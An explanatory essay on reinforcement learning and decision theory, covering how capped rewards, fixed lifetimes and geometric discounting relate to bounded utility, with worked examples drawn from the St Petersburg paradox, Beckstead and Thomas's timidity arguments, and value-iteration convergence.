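# Bounded rewards and discounting as utility bounds in reinforcement learning

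## Rewards, returns and what a bounded utility means

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from the consequences of its actions. After each action, the agent receives a number called the reward. Over many trials, it shifts towards the actions that bring the largest total reward.

Total reward is a sensible goal only if it is a definite number. An agent that earns one point a second forever and an agent that earns two both have infinite totals, so the totals can't be used to rank them. Practitioners therefore keep the goal finite with methods such as capping individual rewards, giving later rewards less weight, averaging rewards, ending the task after a limited time, and rescaling the numbers the learning algorithm uses. Decision theorists have an idea that looks similar, the bounded utility function, which limits how good or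 bad any outcome can be for an agent. They adopted it for different reasons, and philosophers have since worked out its drawbacks. Whether the practitioners' methods amount to bounded utility, and share its drawbacks, depends on which quantity is bounded.

### The loop between agent and environment

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, describes the problem as a loop that repeats at each time step. The agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward, which is always a single number, and finds itself in a new state. The environment includes everything the agent cannot change at will, so by convention the reward calculation lies outside the agent, even when hardware inside a robot performs it.

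One of the chapter's examples is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. It earns +1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery dies and someone has to rescue it. Suppose the robot works a shift of four steps, finds a can on each of the first three, and then has a low battery. It can go home to recharge, for a reward of 0, or search once more. Searching would find a can with probability 0.7 and drain the battery with probability 0.3.

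An episode is one full run of the shift, and its return is the sum of its rewards: 3 if the robot goes home, 4 if it searches and succeeds, and 0 if it searches and fails. A policy is a rule for choosing an action after each possible history, such as "go home when the battery is low" or "always search". The value of a policy is its expected return. From the start of the shift, the first policy has value 3 and the second has value 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.8, so a robot that maximises expected return goes home. If only the last step's reward is counted, the values are 0 and −0.2. The three cans already in the bin add 3 to both values, so they don't affect the choice.

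If R(t) is the reward at step t and T is the last step, the return after step t is G = R(t+1) + R(t+2) + … + R(T), and value is the expectation of G. A large reward does not guarantee a large value. In a grid world from the same chapter, an agent that moves at random collects 10 points on leaving one special cell, but the cell's value is only 8.8 because the move puts the agent near an edge, where it tends to incur penalties.

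Many tasks have no last step. A controller in a chemical plant runs indefinitely, and if it earns +1 at every step, its return is infinite. The same can happen in a task that looks as if it should end, such as balancing a pole. A program that earns +1 for each step the pole stays up has an infinite return if it never drops the pole. The usual solution is to multiply a reward's weight by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each step of delay.

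### Expected utility and its units

Decision theory describes choice under uncertainty in nearly the same terms. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), this is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, and infinite or unbounded value is one of four major challenges to it.

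Utility numbers come from preferences between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. We can measure how much she likes Bangkok by offering her a lottery between the other two and adjusting the odds until she is indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok. If that happens at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up her scale. Its utility is 0.75 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if Amsterdam is set at 1 and Cardiff at 5. The second scale is four times the first plus one, and both rank every gamble the same way. In general, multiplying a utility function by a positive number or adding a constant to it does not change the preferences it represents.

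The size of a utility bound means nothing by itself. Dividing a utility function that runs from 0 to 1,000,000 by a million gives one that runs from 0 to 1, and the agent behaves exactly as before. No such rescaling can turn an unbounded function into a bounded one, so the existence of a bound is a real fact about the agent. The ratio between the whole range and some familiar difference within it is also a real fact about the agent. An agent whose best possible outcome is a trillion times better than a good lunch will take some gambles with a tiny chance of success, whether or not its utility is bounded. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) makes the same point about very high bounds.

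Adding a constant to every reward can change which policy is best, even though adding a constant to a utility function cannot. For example, if an agent in a maze earns −1 for every step before it escapes, adding 2 to each reward means it earns +1 for every step inside, so the best policy is never to leave. This happens because the constant is added once per step, and policies differ in how many steps they take. In an endless discounted task, every policy collects the same extra amount, so the ranking of policies does not change.

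*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives axioms under which the return in reinforcement learning is the agent's utility function. It starts from preferences over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries between histories. If the preferences satisfy the four standard von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity), some utility function on histories represents them. The paper then adds a fifth axiom about how much a preference between two histories weakens when the same step precedes both. With this axiom, the utility of a history equals the reward for its first step plus a discount factor times the utility of the rest, which is the formula for a return. A reward is then only the amount by which one step changes the utility.

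### Three places for a bound

The can-collecting robot's rewards all lie between −3 and +1. This bound on each reward limits what a single step can add or take away, while a bound on the return limits the total for every possible history, however long. The return corresponds to utility, so a bounded return is by definition a bounded utility function, but a bound on each reward may or may not produce one.

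The agent's own estimate of value can also be bounded. Agents typically do not know their environment, so they must estimate how much return a policy will bring. *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2015) defines an agent as a policy together with an estimator, and distinguishes the estimate from the true value. If an estimator's output cannot exceed 100 and two policies have true values of 500 and 900, it may well rate both at 100, and the agent then picks between them arbitrarily. The second policy still has the higher true value, so the agent's inability to tell them apart is a defect of its estimator rather than a feature of its goal.

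A return can be unbounded and still have a finite expected value. For example, a game that awards n points if a fair coin first lands heads on flip n has no maximum score, but its expected score is 2. To compare policies, a reinforcement learner needs expected returns that are finite in the environments it considers. A bounded return guarantees this in every environment, but it is a stronger condition than any one task mathematically requires.

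### The devil's deals

The drawbacks of a bound are easiest to see in a story from *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023). A person on their deathbed holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then to swap that for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999 squared, and so on. Each trade multiplies the payoff by 10 and the probability by 0.999, so the expected number of years grows by a factor of 9.99. After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years that works with a probability below one in 10^21, and they die that night.

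Each trade looks excellent on its own, but accepting the whole series looks insane. Beckstead and Thomas show that there are only three ways to respond. They call an agent timid if it refuses at least one trade, passing up an arbitrarily large increase in a payoff to avoid a slight drop in its probability, however strictly one defines "slight". They call an agent reckless if it will give up any sure payoff, no matter how good, for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one. The third response is to deny that "better than" is transitive, so that each deal can be better than the one before without the last being better than the first. Expected utility theory assumes transitivity, so it leaves only timidity and recklessness.

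Under expected utility, an agent is timid exactly when its utility function has an upper bound. Set the utility of getting nothing at 0, so that a payoff x with probability p is worth p times u(x). If u has no upper bound, the agent is reckless, because for any sure payoff x and any tiny p there is some payoff y with u(y) greater than u(x)/p, and the agent prefers a gamble that gives y with probability p. If u has a least upper bound U, some payoff x has a utility above 99.9% of U. Any payoff at a probability 0.1% lower is worth at most 99.9% of U, so the agent keeps a sure x whatever payoff the devil offers at that probability. The same argument works for any other percentage.

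To see where such an agent stops, suppose its utility for n happy years is n/(n + 100), which approaches 1 but never reaches it.

| Trades accepted | Years | Probability | Utility of the years | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.9990 | 0.0909 | 0.0908 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.9980 | 0.5000 | 0.4990 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.9970 | 0.9091 | 0.9064 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.9960 | 0.9901 | 0.9861 |
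| 5 | 100,000 | 0.9950 | 0.9990 | 0.9940 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 0.9940 | 0.9999 | 0.9939 |

The agent takes five trades and refuses the sixth. It would refuse even if the devil offered 10^50,000 years in that single trade. A bound is attractive because stopping at a 99.5% chance of 100,000 happy years does not seem foolish.

Diminishing returns alone do not bound utility. A logarithmic utility function grows ever more slowly but has no ceiling, so an agent with one is cautious about ordinary gambles but still reckless about tiny chances of enormous payoffs. A floor on utility makes an agent negatively timid, meaning that past some point it will accept any amount of extra suffering in exchange for a slightly lower probability of suffering at all. Beckstead and Thomas find this even harder to accept than timidity about good outcomes, since further years of misery do not seem to matter less and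 less.

### Five charges against timidity

Beckstead and Thomas end their case against timidity by listing its drawbacks. The first three apply to every timid theory, and the last two apply to all those they examined, including expected utility with a bound. They leave open whether some other timid theory could avoid the last two.

1. A timid agent refuses excellent trades at low risk. This is the refusal of the sixth deal above: ten times the years, or any multiple, for a 0.1% cut in the probability.

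2. A small loss in an unlikely payoff can outweigh any gain in a much likelier one. Suppose a mechanism saves 1,000 lives with probability 0.1, and a timid agent thinks this no worse than saving any number of lives with probability 0.099. Now improve the mechanism in stages. At each stage it saves ten times as many lives as before in the 0.099 branch, and one life fewer in the remaining 0.001 branch. After 1,000 stages it saves 10^1,003 lives with probability 0.099 and nobody otherwise, which by hypothesis is no improvement on the start. So at some stage the agent must have balked at a tenfold gain because of one life lost in a branch 99 times less likely.

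3. The ranking of options depends on facts that the options do not affect, including remote ones. If great things happened long ago in distant galaxies, utility may already be near its ceiling, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would then add next to nothing. The general version is stranger. Say that n lives may come to exist in another galaxy with probability p, whatever anyone does here. One option creates n lives here with a tiny probability q, in a case where the distant lives do not appear. Another creates a trillion times as many lives here with probability p, a trillion times larger than q, but in the case where the distant lives do appear. For some such numbers a timid agent does not prefer the second option, because in total it trades a slightly lower probability of some lives for a much larger number of them.

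4. Near the top of the scale a timid agent is extremely averse to risk. Toss a fair coin. Option A gives 10^10 happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Option B gives 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10^10 years already come close enough to the ceiling, the extra second outweighs the other 70 orders of magnitude and A wins. A floor produces the reverse. In an example of Kosonen's, an even chance of one more person getting a lollipop can make up for an even chance of a vast number of additional unhappy lives.

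5. Some long shots remain attractive. In a utopia with a well-documented happy history, historians cannot quite rule out that an earlier generation faked the records and that the past was horrible. One policy modestly benefits everyone if the records are true. Another benefits a few people, and only if they are fake. Suppose the records are true with probability 0.999, and that utility is then so near its ceiling that the large benefit adds only 0.000001. If they are fake there is room to rise, and the small benefit adds 0.01. The first policy is worth about 0.000001 and the second 0.00001, so the agent bets on the conspiracy theory.

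These objections apply under different conditions. The first and fourth apply only to an agent that is close to its utility ceiling or could get close. The third applies only if the utility function counts things the agent cannot influence, which is natural for a moral theory but much less so for an agent that cares only about its own rewards. How strongly the objections count against a particular device therefore depends on what the bounded quantity covers and where in its range the agent operates.

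### What recklessness costs

An agent whose utility has no upper bound avoids the first objection but faces the St Petersburg gamble. Nicolaus Bernoulli posed an early version in 1713. In the modern version, a fair coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the player wins 2^n dollars if that happens on toss n. The expected payoff is 1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + …, which is infinite because every term equals 1. A player who maximises expected money should therefore pay any finite price for a game that pays $4 or less three times out of four.

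The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes the first solutions. In 1728 Gabriel Cramér proposed a cap on the value of money, writing that a sensible man would get no more pleasure from a larger sum than from 10 or 20 million coins. With prizes capped at 2^24 dollars, about 17 million, the expected payoff falls to 25 dollars. Cramér also suggested valuing money by its square root, and Daniel Bernoulli proposed the logarithm in 1738. Both functions give the original game a finite expected utility. But neither has an upper limit, so raising the prizes until toss n pays 2^n units of utility restores the paradox, and only a bound on utility prevents this.

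Richard Jeffrey objected that anyone who offers the St. Petersburg game is lying, since no bank could cover its unlimited payouts. But a player who assigns any probability above zero to the offer being genuine still has an infinite expected payoff. This reply applies especially to agents such as AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised learner, which gives some weight to every computable environment.

The St Petersburg gamble is worth an infinite price, so it is better than every one of its possible prizes, each of which is finite. This violates a principle that Beckstead and Thomas call prospect-outcome dominance, which says that if one option is strictly better than each possible outcome of another, it is strictly better than the other. Given two independent St Petersburg tickets, the first is better than any prize the second could yield, yet it is not better than the second ticket. Beckstead and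 Thomas also derive the problem without expected utility. For any payoff, recklessness implies that there is a second payoff such that a half chance of it is better than the first for sure, a third such that a quarter chance of it is better than the second for sure, and so on. A gamble that combines these chances is again better than each of its outcomes, unless one gives up the even more basic principle that an option whose outcome is at least as good in every case is at least as good overall.

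The violation can cost the agent money. In a case that Kosonen takes from Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Yoaav Isaacs, an agent holds a slightly improved St Petersburg ticket. It knows that once it sees its prize, it will pay $100 to exchange it for a fresh ordinary ticket, because any finite prize is worth less than the gamble. To prevent this exchange, it pays $50 now to receive no further offers, though it could have kept what it had for free by declining every offer.

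Recklessness also applies to infinite payoffs. For any probability p above zero, if some finite payoff at probability p beats a sure thing, then an infinite payoff at probability p beats it too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a civilisation that spends almost all its resources looking for infinite value, despite being nearly certain that it is unattainable, when it could have built a finite utopia.

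Many decision theorists treat bounded utility as the orthodox view because of arguments of this kind. Kenneth Arrow held that a rational agent's utility function should be bounded because the St Petersburg paradox arises otherwise. The standard axioms, above all continuity, force a bound once they apply to gambles with infinitely many outcomes. Bowling and colleagues' theorem covers only lotteries over finitely many histories, so a reinforcement learning agent can satisfy all five of their axioms with or without an upper bound on its return.

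The St Petersburg gamble also weakens the third charge. The story of the distant galaxy relies on separability, the principle that adding the same unaffected background to two options never changes which is better. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) shows that this principle cannot hold without restriction. Let W be a gamble that creates 2^n happy lives with probability 1/2^n, and let X and Y have the same probabilities with one life fewer in each outcome. W is clearly better than X and better than Y. By separability, one copy of W here and another in a distant galaxy must be better than X here and Y there. But a fair coin can link the gambles so that on heads X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many as W, and on tails X and Y swap roles. In every case, the supposedly better pair then creates exactly as many lives in total as the other.

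If separability is restricted to gambles with finitely many outcomes, it avoids the contradiction and still supports recklessness, although Russell asks what could justify the restriction. Beckstead and Thomas had already allowed that modest violations of separability might be acceptable, and objected to the drastic ones. On that reading, the third charge is still an objection to how much remote facts can change a bounded agent's choices, but no longer to their having any influence at all.

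## Why a limit on each reward does not limit utility

If each reward lies between 0 and 1, an agent's return over N steps lies between 0 and N. This limits how fast the return can grow. But if N has no limit, neither does the return, because a history with a reward of 1 at every step will exceed any given total if it lasts long enough.

Bounded rewards do not even guarantee that an endless task has a return. *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning* (Liu and Koenig, 2005) gives the example of a loop whose rewards alternate between +1 and −1. The running total alternates between 1 and 0 and never settles. If the +1 reward is replaced with +2, the total grows to infinity.

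### A St Petersburg gamble on length of life

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for every step it is alive. At ages 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, it tosses a fair coin and dies if it lands heads, so it dies at age 2^n with probability 1/2^n. This is the St Petersburg gamble with steps of life in place of dollars. The agent's expected return is infinite, even though no single reward exceeds 1 and the probability of surviving every toss is zero.

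Three quarters of these lives end by the fourth step, but an agent that maximises expected return would still give up a guaranteed life of a billion steps for one of these lives drawn at random.

The gamble depends on a risk of death that falls with age. The chance of surviving past age t shrinks only about as fast as 1/t, which is too slow for the expected lifetime to be finite. Under any fixed rule for choosing actions, the expected lifetime is finite in a task that has finitely many states and is certain to end. Liu and Koenig point out that the chance of still being in such a task after t steps shrinks at least geometrically, while rewards add up only linearly. An environment that offers the gamble must track an age with no upper limit, which a short program with a counter can do.

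The same agent accepts every deal the devil offers about length of life. Its utility is proportional to the number of years it lives, so every trade raises its expected return. If the devil kept offering deals forever, the agent's chance of living even one more year would tend to zero. In Beckstead and Thomas's terms, the agent is reckless, even though each of its rewards is tightly bounded.

### Four claims about boundedness

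"The rewards are bounded, so the agent's utility is bounded" runs together several claims that can come apart:

1. Each reward lies between two fixed numbers.
2. In a given environment, every policy has a finite expected return.
3. In that environment, a single number bounds all of those expected returns.
4. The return itself lies between two fixed numbers over all possible histories.

If return is the agent's utility, the fourth claim means that the utility function is bounded. The fourth claim implies the third in every environment, and the third implies the second. Without discounting, the first claim implies none of the others. All four tasks below give a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, so the first claim holds for each.

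| Task | Every policy's expected return is finite | One bound covers them all | The return is bounded over all histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends after m steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ends with probability δ at each step | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pays for time spent waiting | Only if policies cannot randomise | No | No |
| St Petersburg lifetime | No | No | No |

In the waiting task, the agent earns nothing until it presses a button. It then earns 1 per step for as many steps as it waited, and the task ends. A policy of waiting k steps has a return of k, so every policy's return is finite, but the returns have no upper bound. No policy is best, because waiting one step longer before pressing always earns more, while never pressing earns 0.

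The second claim also fails if the agent can toss coins. It can wait 2^n steps with probability 1/2^n, which gives it a St Petersburg gamble. An agent can construct a similar gamble whenever rewards are never negative and expected returns have no common bound. It picks policies with expected returns of at least 2, 4, 8 and so on, and follows the nth with probability 1/2^n. The second claim also implies the third when rewards are never negative and the task has finitely many states and actions. Liu and Koenig cite a standard result that if every policy in such a task has a finite expected return, the best achievable expected return is finite too.

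The gap between the third and fourth claims is more common in practice. Consider a task that ends with probability δ = 0.01 after each step, whatever the agent does. Its expected length is 1/δ = 100 steps, so every policy has an expected return between 0 and 100. But the task can last any number of steps. It lasts a million with probability of about 10^−4,365, and such a history can be worth a million points. The utility function therefore has no upper bound, and the agent is reckless.

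An observer who saw the agent only in this task would not notice its recklessness, because a reckless agent behaves strangely only if it has an option whose payoff is large enough to make up for its small probability. Here, the agent survives y steps with probability 0.99^y, so the chance of a payoff of y points is worth at most y × 0.99^y. This peaks at about 37, when y is near 100. At 1,000 steps it is 0.04, and it keeps falling towards zero because the probability of a long life shrinks faster than its payoff grows.

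Suppose the task also has a lever that ends it at once, but the agent assigns a probability of one in a million to the hypothesis that pulling the lever instead gives it a billion steps at full reward. Pulling the lever then has an expected return of 1,000, while the ordinary task offers at most 100, so the agent pulls it and almost certainly gets nothing. The agent has the same goal as before but different beliefs about the environment. The second and third claims depend on the environment, so they can fail as soon as the agent enters a new one or becomes unsure which one it is in.

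A constant chance δ of ending at each step gives a reward t steps away the same expected weight, (1 − δ)^t, as discounting does, but the return still depends on how long the task lasts. Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, compare two versions of a one-state task with a reward of −0.2 per step. One has a discount factor of 0.9, and the other continues with probability 0.9 after each step. Both have an expected return of −2, so an agent that cares only about expected return values them equally. The discounted return is −2 in every history, while the undiscounted return is −0.2 if the task ends after one step and −200 if it lasts a thousand. Su and colleagues found that as they made the agent more averse to risk, the value of the terminating version fell and that of the discounted version did not change.

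A finite expected return also does not guarantee a finite expected utility when utility is some other function of the return. In another of Liu and Koenig's examples, an agent tries to reach a goal and succeeds with probability 1/2 on each attempt. It can choose attempts that cost 1 or 2 each, for an expected total cost of 2 or 4. If the agent's utility is −2^w, where w is the total cost, the attempts that cost 1 give an expected utility of −(2 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 + …), which is minus infinity. The attempts that cost 2 also give minus infinity, so the agent cannot rank the two policies, even though the first costs half as much for the same number of attempts.

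### When rewards grow

Discounting has the opposite weakness. If no reward exceeds 1, a discount factor γ below 1 keeps the return from exceeding 1/(1 − γ), a bound that *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives for rewards in any fixed range. Without a fixed range, the derivation fails. Suppose that rewards start at 1 and grow by a factor g per step, as the income from reinvested money might. The discounted return is then

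1 + gγ + (gγ)² + (gγ)³ + …

If gγ is below 1, this sum is 1/(1 − gγ). If gγ equals 1, growth cancels the discounting and every term is 1. If it is above 1, each step contributes more than the one before. With a discount factor of 0.99 and growth of 1% per step, the return is 10,000. With growth of 2%, the first thousand steps alone contribute about 1.75 million, and the total has no limit.

So bounded rewards are neither necessary nor sufficient for bounded utility. In this example, if rewards can grow by at most 1% per step, they have no ceiling, but no history is worth more than 10,000. An agent with bounded rewards or discounting alone can be reckless, but combining the two rules this out.

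The same threshold applies when a process ends at random, with the probability of continuing in place of the discount factor. In *Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models*, Baier, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) study processes in which rewards multiply instead of adding up. In one example, a payoff triples at each step and the process stops with probability 1/2. The process is certain to stop eventually, but the expected payoff is infinite because each extra step triples the payoff and only halves its probability. If the process added 3 at each step instead, the expected total would be 6, because it takes two steps on average.

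Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, describes a case on the safe side of the threshold. An agent walks along a cliff on the highest of three paths. Each step there earns 25 and multiplies the weight of all later rewards by 1.2, the reverse of discounting. At each step, the agent has a 50% chance of falling to the middle path, where the rest of the walk is worth 80. Its expected utility U satisfies U = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5 × U + 0.5 × 80), so U = 182.5. An agent that never fell would collect an unlimited total, but the probability of this is zero.

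Pitis uses this example against an argument by Meyer (1976) and Epstein (1983) that a rational agent's discount factor cannot exceed 1. They assumed that every sequence of states and actions has a utility and that these utilities are bounded. If some step had a factor above 1, repeating it before a given outcome would push the utility past any bound. Pitis replies that an agent doesn't have to rank sequences that cannot occur, just as a chess player doesn't have to evaluate a game in which White plays the same pawn move forever.

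That seems right about the endless walk on the high path, but utility is still unbounded in this example. The agent can stay on the high path for any finite number of steps n before it trips. Such a history has probability 1/2^n and is worth 205 × 1.2^n − 125. For n = 20, that is about 7,700 points with a probability of about one in a million. Utility is therefore unbounded even among the histories that can occur, and the expected value is finite only because the long ones are so rare.

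Economists often need to handle unbounded rewards because common models of saving put no ceiling on the utility of consumption, but the classical theory assumes one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts David Blackwell's 1965 proof about the operation that computes each state's value from the values of the states that may follow. Blackwell showed that applying the operation to any two sets of value estimates shrinks the largest difference between them to at most γ times its previous size. Repeating the operation therefore leads to a single bounded solution. With unbounded rewards, the largest difference may be infinite, and multiplying it by γ leaves it infinite.

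The standard remedy is to measure values relative to a weight that grows with the state. For a saver, the weight might be wealth plus a constant. Toda (2023), in *Unbounded Markov Dynamic Programming with Weighted Supremum Norm Perov Contractions*, credits this method to Lippman and Wessels in the 1970s. Blackwell's argument then works if rewards are at most some multiple of the weight and the discount factor times the weight's expected growth factor is below 1. Earlier versions required this growth condition to hold in every state. With a discount factor of 0.95, they ruled out any year in which a saver expects to earn more than about 5%, which excludes ordinary stocks. Toda shows that the condition only needs to hold on average over the long run.

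This weaker condition is close to the best possible, because the optimal value in Toda's savings problem is infinite when the long-run product exceeds 1. Toda proves this with plans that save everything until year T and then spend it all. Suppose wealth grows by 20% a year, the discount factor is 0.95, and spending c gives a utility of 2√c. Each year of delay then multiplies the discounted utility by 0.95 × √1.2, or about 1.04. A saver who starts with one unit of wealth gets a discounted utility of 2 by spending it now and about 108 by waiting a century. As in the waiting task, every such plan has a finite value, waiting longer is always better, and never spending gives zero utility.

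Growth conditions make expected returns finite, so an agent can compare its options, but they do not necessarily bound utility. Under Toda's condition, a state's value is at most a fixed multiple of its weight, and the weight can be arbitrarily large. Growth conditions can also allow an unusually long run of good years to raise the discounted return above any limit, provided such runs are rare enough.

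### What a fixed lifetime does

The simplest way to bound an undiscounted return is to limit the number of steps. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and every history ends by step m, no return can exceed m. Dividing the total by the number of steps would also bound the result, between 0 and 1, but the agent would then maximise average reward per step rather than total reward.

With a fixed lifetime, the St Petersburg gamble has a small expected return. If the agent's life must end at age 2^20, or about a million steps, the expected return is 21. The agent also stops accepting the devil's deals at some point. An agent that counts at most a million years accepts six trades, which give it the full million years with probability 0.994. It refuses the seventh because the extra years fall outside its lifetime and add nothing.

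This agent's utility rises linearly up to m and is flat beyond it, so for payoffs below m it is as willing to gamble as an agent with no limit. With a lifetime of 10^12 steps, it would give up a guaranteed 1,000 steps for any chance better than one in a billion of a full life. The choice of m therefore matters a great deal for an agent like AIXI, which considers every computable environment.

The limit on the number of steps must also hold in every history. If a task nearly always ends by step m but sometimes runs longer, it has only the weaker guarantee that applies to a task with a constant chance of ending at each step.

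### Adding a constant to every reward

A fixed lifetime also removes a difference between rewards and utilities, which is that a constant added to every reward can change the agent's preferences. If a designer adds c to each reward, the return over N steps becomes

(R(1) + c) + (R(2) + c) + … + (R(N) + c) = G + cN

where G is the original return. When every history has exactly m steps, the extra term is always cm and the ranking of policies stays the same. It also stays the same if the task ends with a fixed probability δ at each step, since every policy then gains c/δ in expectation. When the agent's actions affect N, the extra term rewards or punishes long histories.

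For example, suppose a delivery robot can finish its round in 20 steps for a return of 10, or take 100 steps for a return of 6. Adding c to each reward raises the first return by 20c and the second by 100c, so the two are equal when 80c = 4, or c = 0.05. At c = 0.1 they are 12 and 16, and the robot prefers the slower round. In general, the preference reverses once c exceeds the difference in expected return divided by the difference in expected length. If the lengths can differ enough, even a very small constant will reverse it.

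The effect is most extreme in the St Petersburg lifetime, where the expected length is infinite. With a reward of 0 at each step, the life is worth 0. With a reward of 0.001, it is worth more than any finite life with bounded rewards, and with −0.001, it is worth less than any of them. Discounting limits the effect but does not remove it, because adding a constant c to each reward then adds c(1 − γ^N)/(1 − γ) to the utility of a life of N steps, which still depends on N but never exceeds c/(1 − γ) for positive c.

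The zero point of the reward scale matters in such tasks because the steps after the end count as zero. Su and colleagues model the end as a state that the agent never leaves and that always gives a reward of 0. They note that this state can represent a goal when all other rewards are negative and an undesirable ending when they are all positive. Adding 1 to rewards between −1 and 0 can therefore turn an agent that hurries to finish into one that avoids finishing. To preserve the agent's preferences, the designer would also have to add 1 to the reward at every step after the end, which makes the total infinite unless there is discounting.

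The can-collecting robot shows how easily this can happen. Its rewards run from −3 to +1, and a designer who wants them between 0 and 1 might add 3 and divide by 4. The division is harmless, but because of the added 3, a step that used to give a reward of 0 now gives 0.75. This matters if the robot can end its shift by docking once it has found all the cans. Docking and standing idle used to be equally good at that point, but now the robot gets 0.75 for each idle step for as long as the shift lasts, so it never docks.

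## How geometric discounting keeps returns finite

A fixed lifetime bounds the return by ignoring everything after the last step. Geometric discounting needs no last step, because it shrinks the weight of a reward by the same factor γ for every step of delay. The discounted return after step t is

G(t) = R(t+1) + γR(t+2) + γ²R(t+3) + …

Suppose every reward lies between −R_max and R_max. The return is highest if every reward equals R_max, so the bound depends on the sum of the weights. Let S be the sum of the first N weights, 1 + γ + … + γ^(N−1). Subtracting γS from S cancels every term except the first and last, leaving S − γS = 1 − γ^N, so

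S = (1 − γ^N)/(1 − γ)

The sum of the first N discount weights is less than 1/(1 − γ) for every N. If each reward lies between −R_max and R_max, every history therefore has a return between −R_max/(1 − γ) and R_max/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, no history has a return above 100. The bound holds in every environment, so an agent that maximises this return has a bounded utility function.

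### Why repeated updating converges

Discounting also makes values easier to compute. The return satisfies G(t) = R(t+1) + γG(t+1), so the value of a state can be written in terms of the values of the states that may follow. For an agent that always takes the best action, this gives the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = the largest value, over all actions a, of [expected reward for a in s + γ × expected V(next state)]

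The unknown V appears on both sides. The standard method, value iteration, starts with a guess for every state, computes the right-hand side, and uses the results as the next guess. If γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, the guesses converge to the true values, because each update shrinks differences in the way Blackwell showed:

1. Take two sets of guesses that differ by at most D in any state.
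2. For a given action, both sets use the same reward and the same probabilities for the next state. Their updated numbers differ only by γ times an average of differences no larger than D, so they differ by at most γD.
3. The update keeps the number for the best action. If two lists differ by at most γD in each entry, their largest entries also differ by at most γD.
4. The true values satisfy the equation, so the update leaves them unchanged. Comparing any guess with them shows that each update cuts its largest error to at most γ times what it was.

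At γ = 0.99, 459 updates are enough to divide the error by 100, while at γ = 0.999 it can take 4,603. At γ = 1, the argument doesn't guarantee that the error shrinks. For example, in a task with one state and a reward of 1 per step, guesses that start at 0 become 1, 2, 3 and so on without limit. With γ = 0.99, they become 1, 1.99, 2.97 and approach 100.

*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) gives this convergence as one of three reasons discounted returns are easier to work with than average rewards. Deep learning systems only approximate the update with a neural network, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

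### The effective horizon

The first N steps carry a fraction 1 − γ^N of the total discount weight. The effective horizon is the number of steps needed to reach a chosen fraction, such as 99%. A common rule of thumb uses 1/(1 − γ) steps, which cover about 63% of the weight when γ is close to 1.

| γ | 1/(1 − γ) | Steps holding 99% of the weight | Weight of a reward 1,000 steps away | Longest delay at which 10 points beat 1 point now |
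|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 90 | 5 × 10^−23 | 44 steps |
| 0.99 | 100 | 459 | 0.00004 | 229 steps |
| 0.997 | 333 | 1,533 | 0.05 | 766 steps |
| 0.9995 | 2,000 | 9,209 | 0.61 | 4,604 steps |

When γ is close to 1, small changes in it greatly affect the weight of distant rewards. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.997 multiplies the weight of a reward 1,000 steps away by more than 1,000.

Dewanto and Gallagher also give the horizon in units of reward. If an agent ignores all rewards after the first τ steps, the error in its return is at most γ^τ × R_max/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, ignoring rewards after the first 459 steps changes the return by less than 1, out of a maximum of 100.

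The physical time that a horizon covers depends on the length of each step. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), which trains controllers for a type of rocket engine, sets γ so that 1/(1 − γ) steps always cover the same physical time. An agent that acts twice as often therefore needs a horizon of twice as many steps. This makes learning harder, because more actions could have caused any given result.

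### Discounting as a chance of ending

If a task has a constant probability 1 − γ of ending after each step, later rewards get the same expected weight as they do under discounting, so γ can also represent the probability that the task continues.

This interpretation is literally true when something outside the agent's control may stop the agent at any moment, such as an engine failure or a person switching off a robot. Discounting can also describe a preference for earlier rewards. Dewanto and Gallagher say that in such cases the discount is part of the environment.

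Even then, the interpretation holds only for expected returns, and it assumes that the agent's behaviour does not affect the chance of ending. A robot that searches with a low battery is more likely to stop than one that goes home to recharge, but a constant γ implies the same risk for both.

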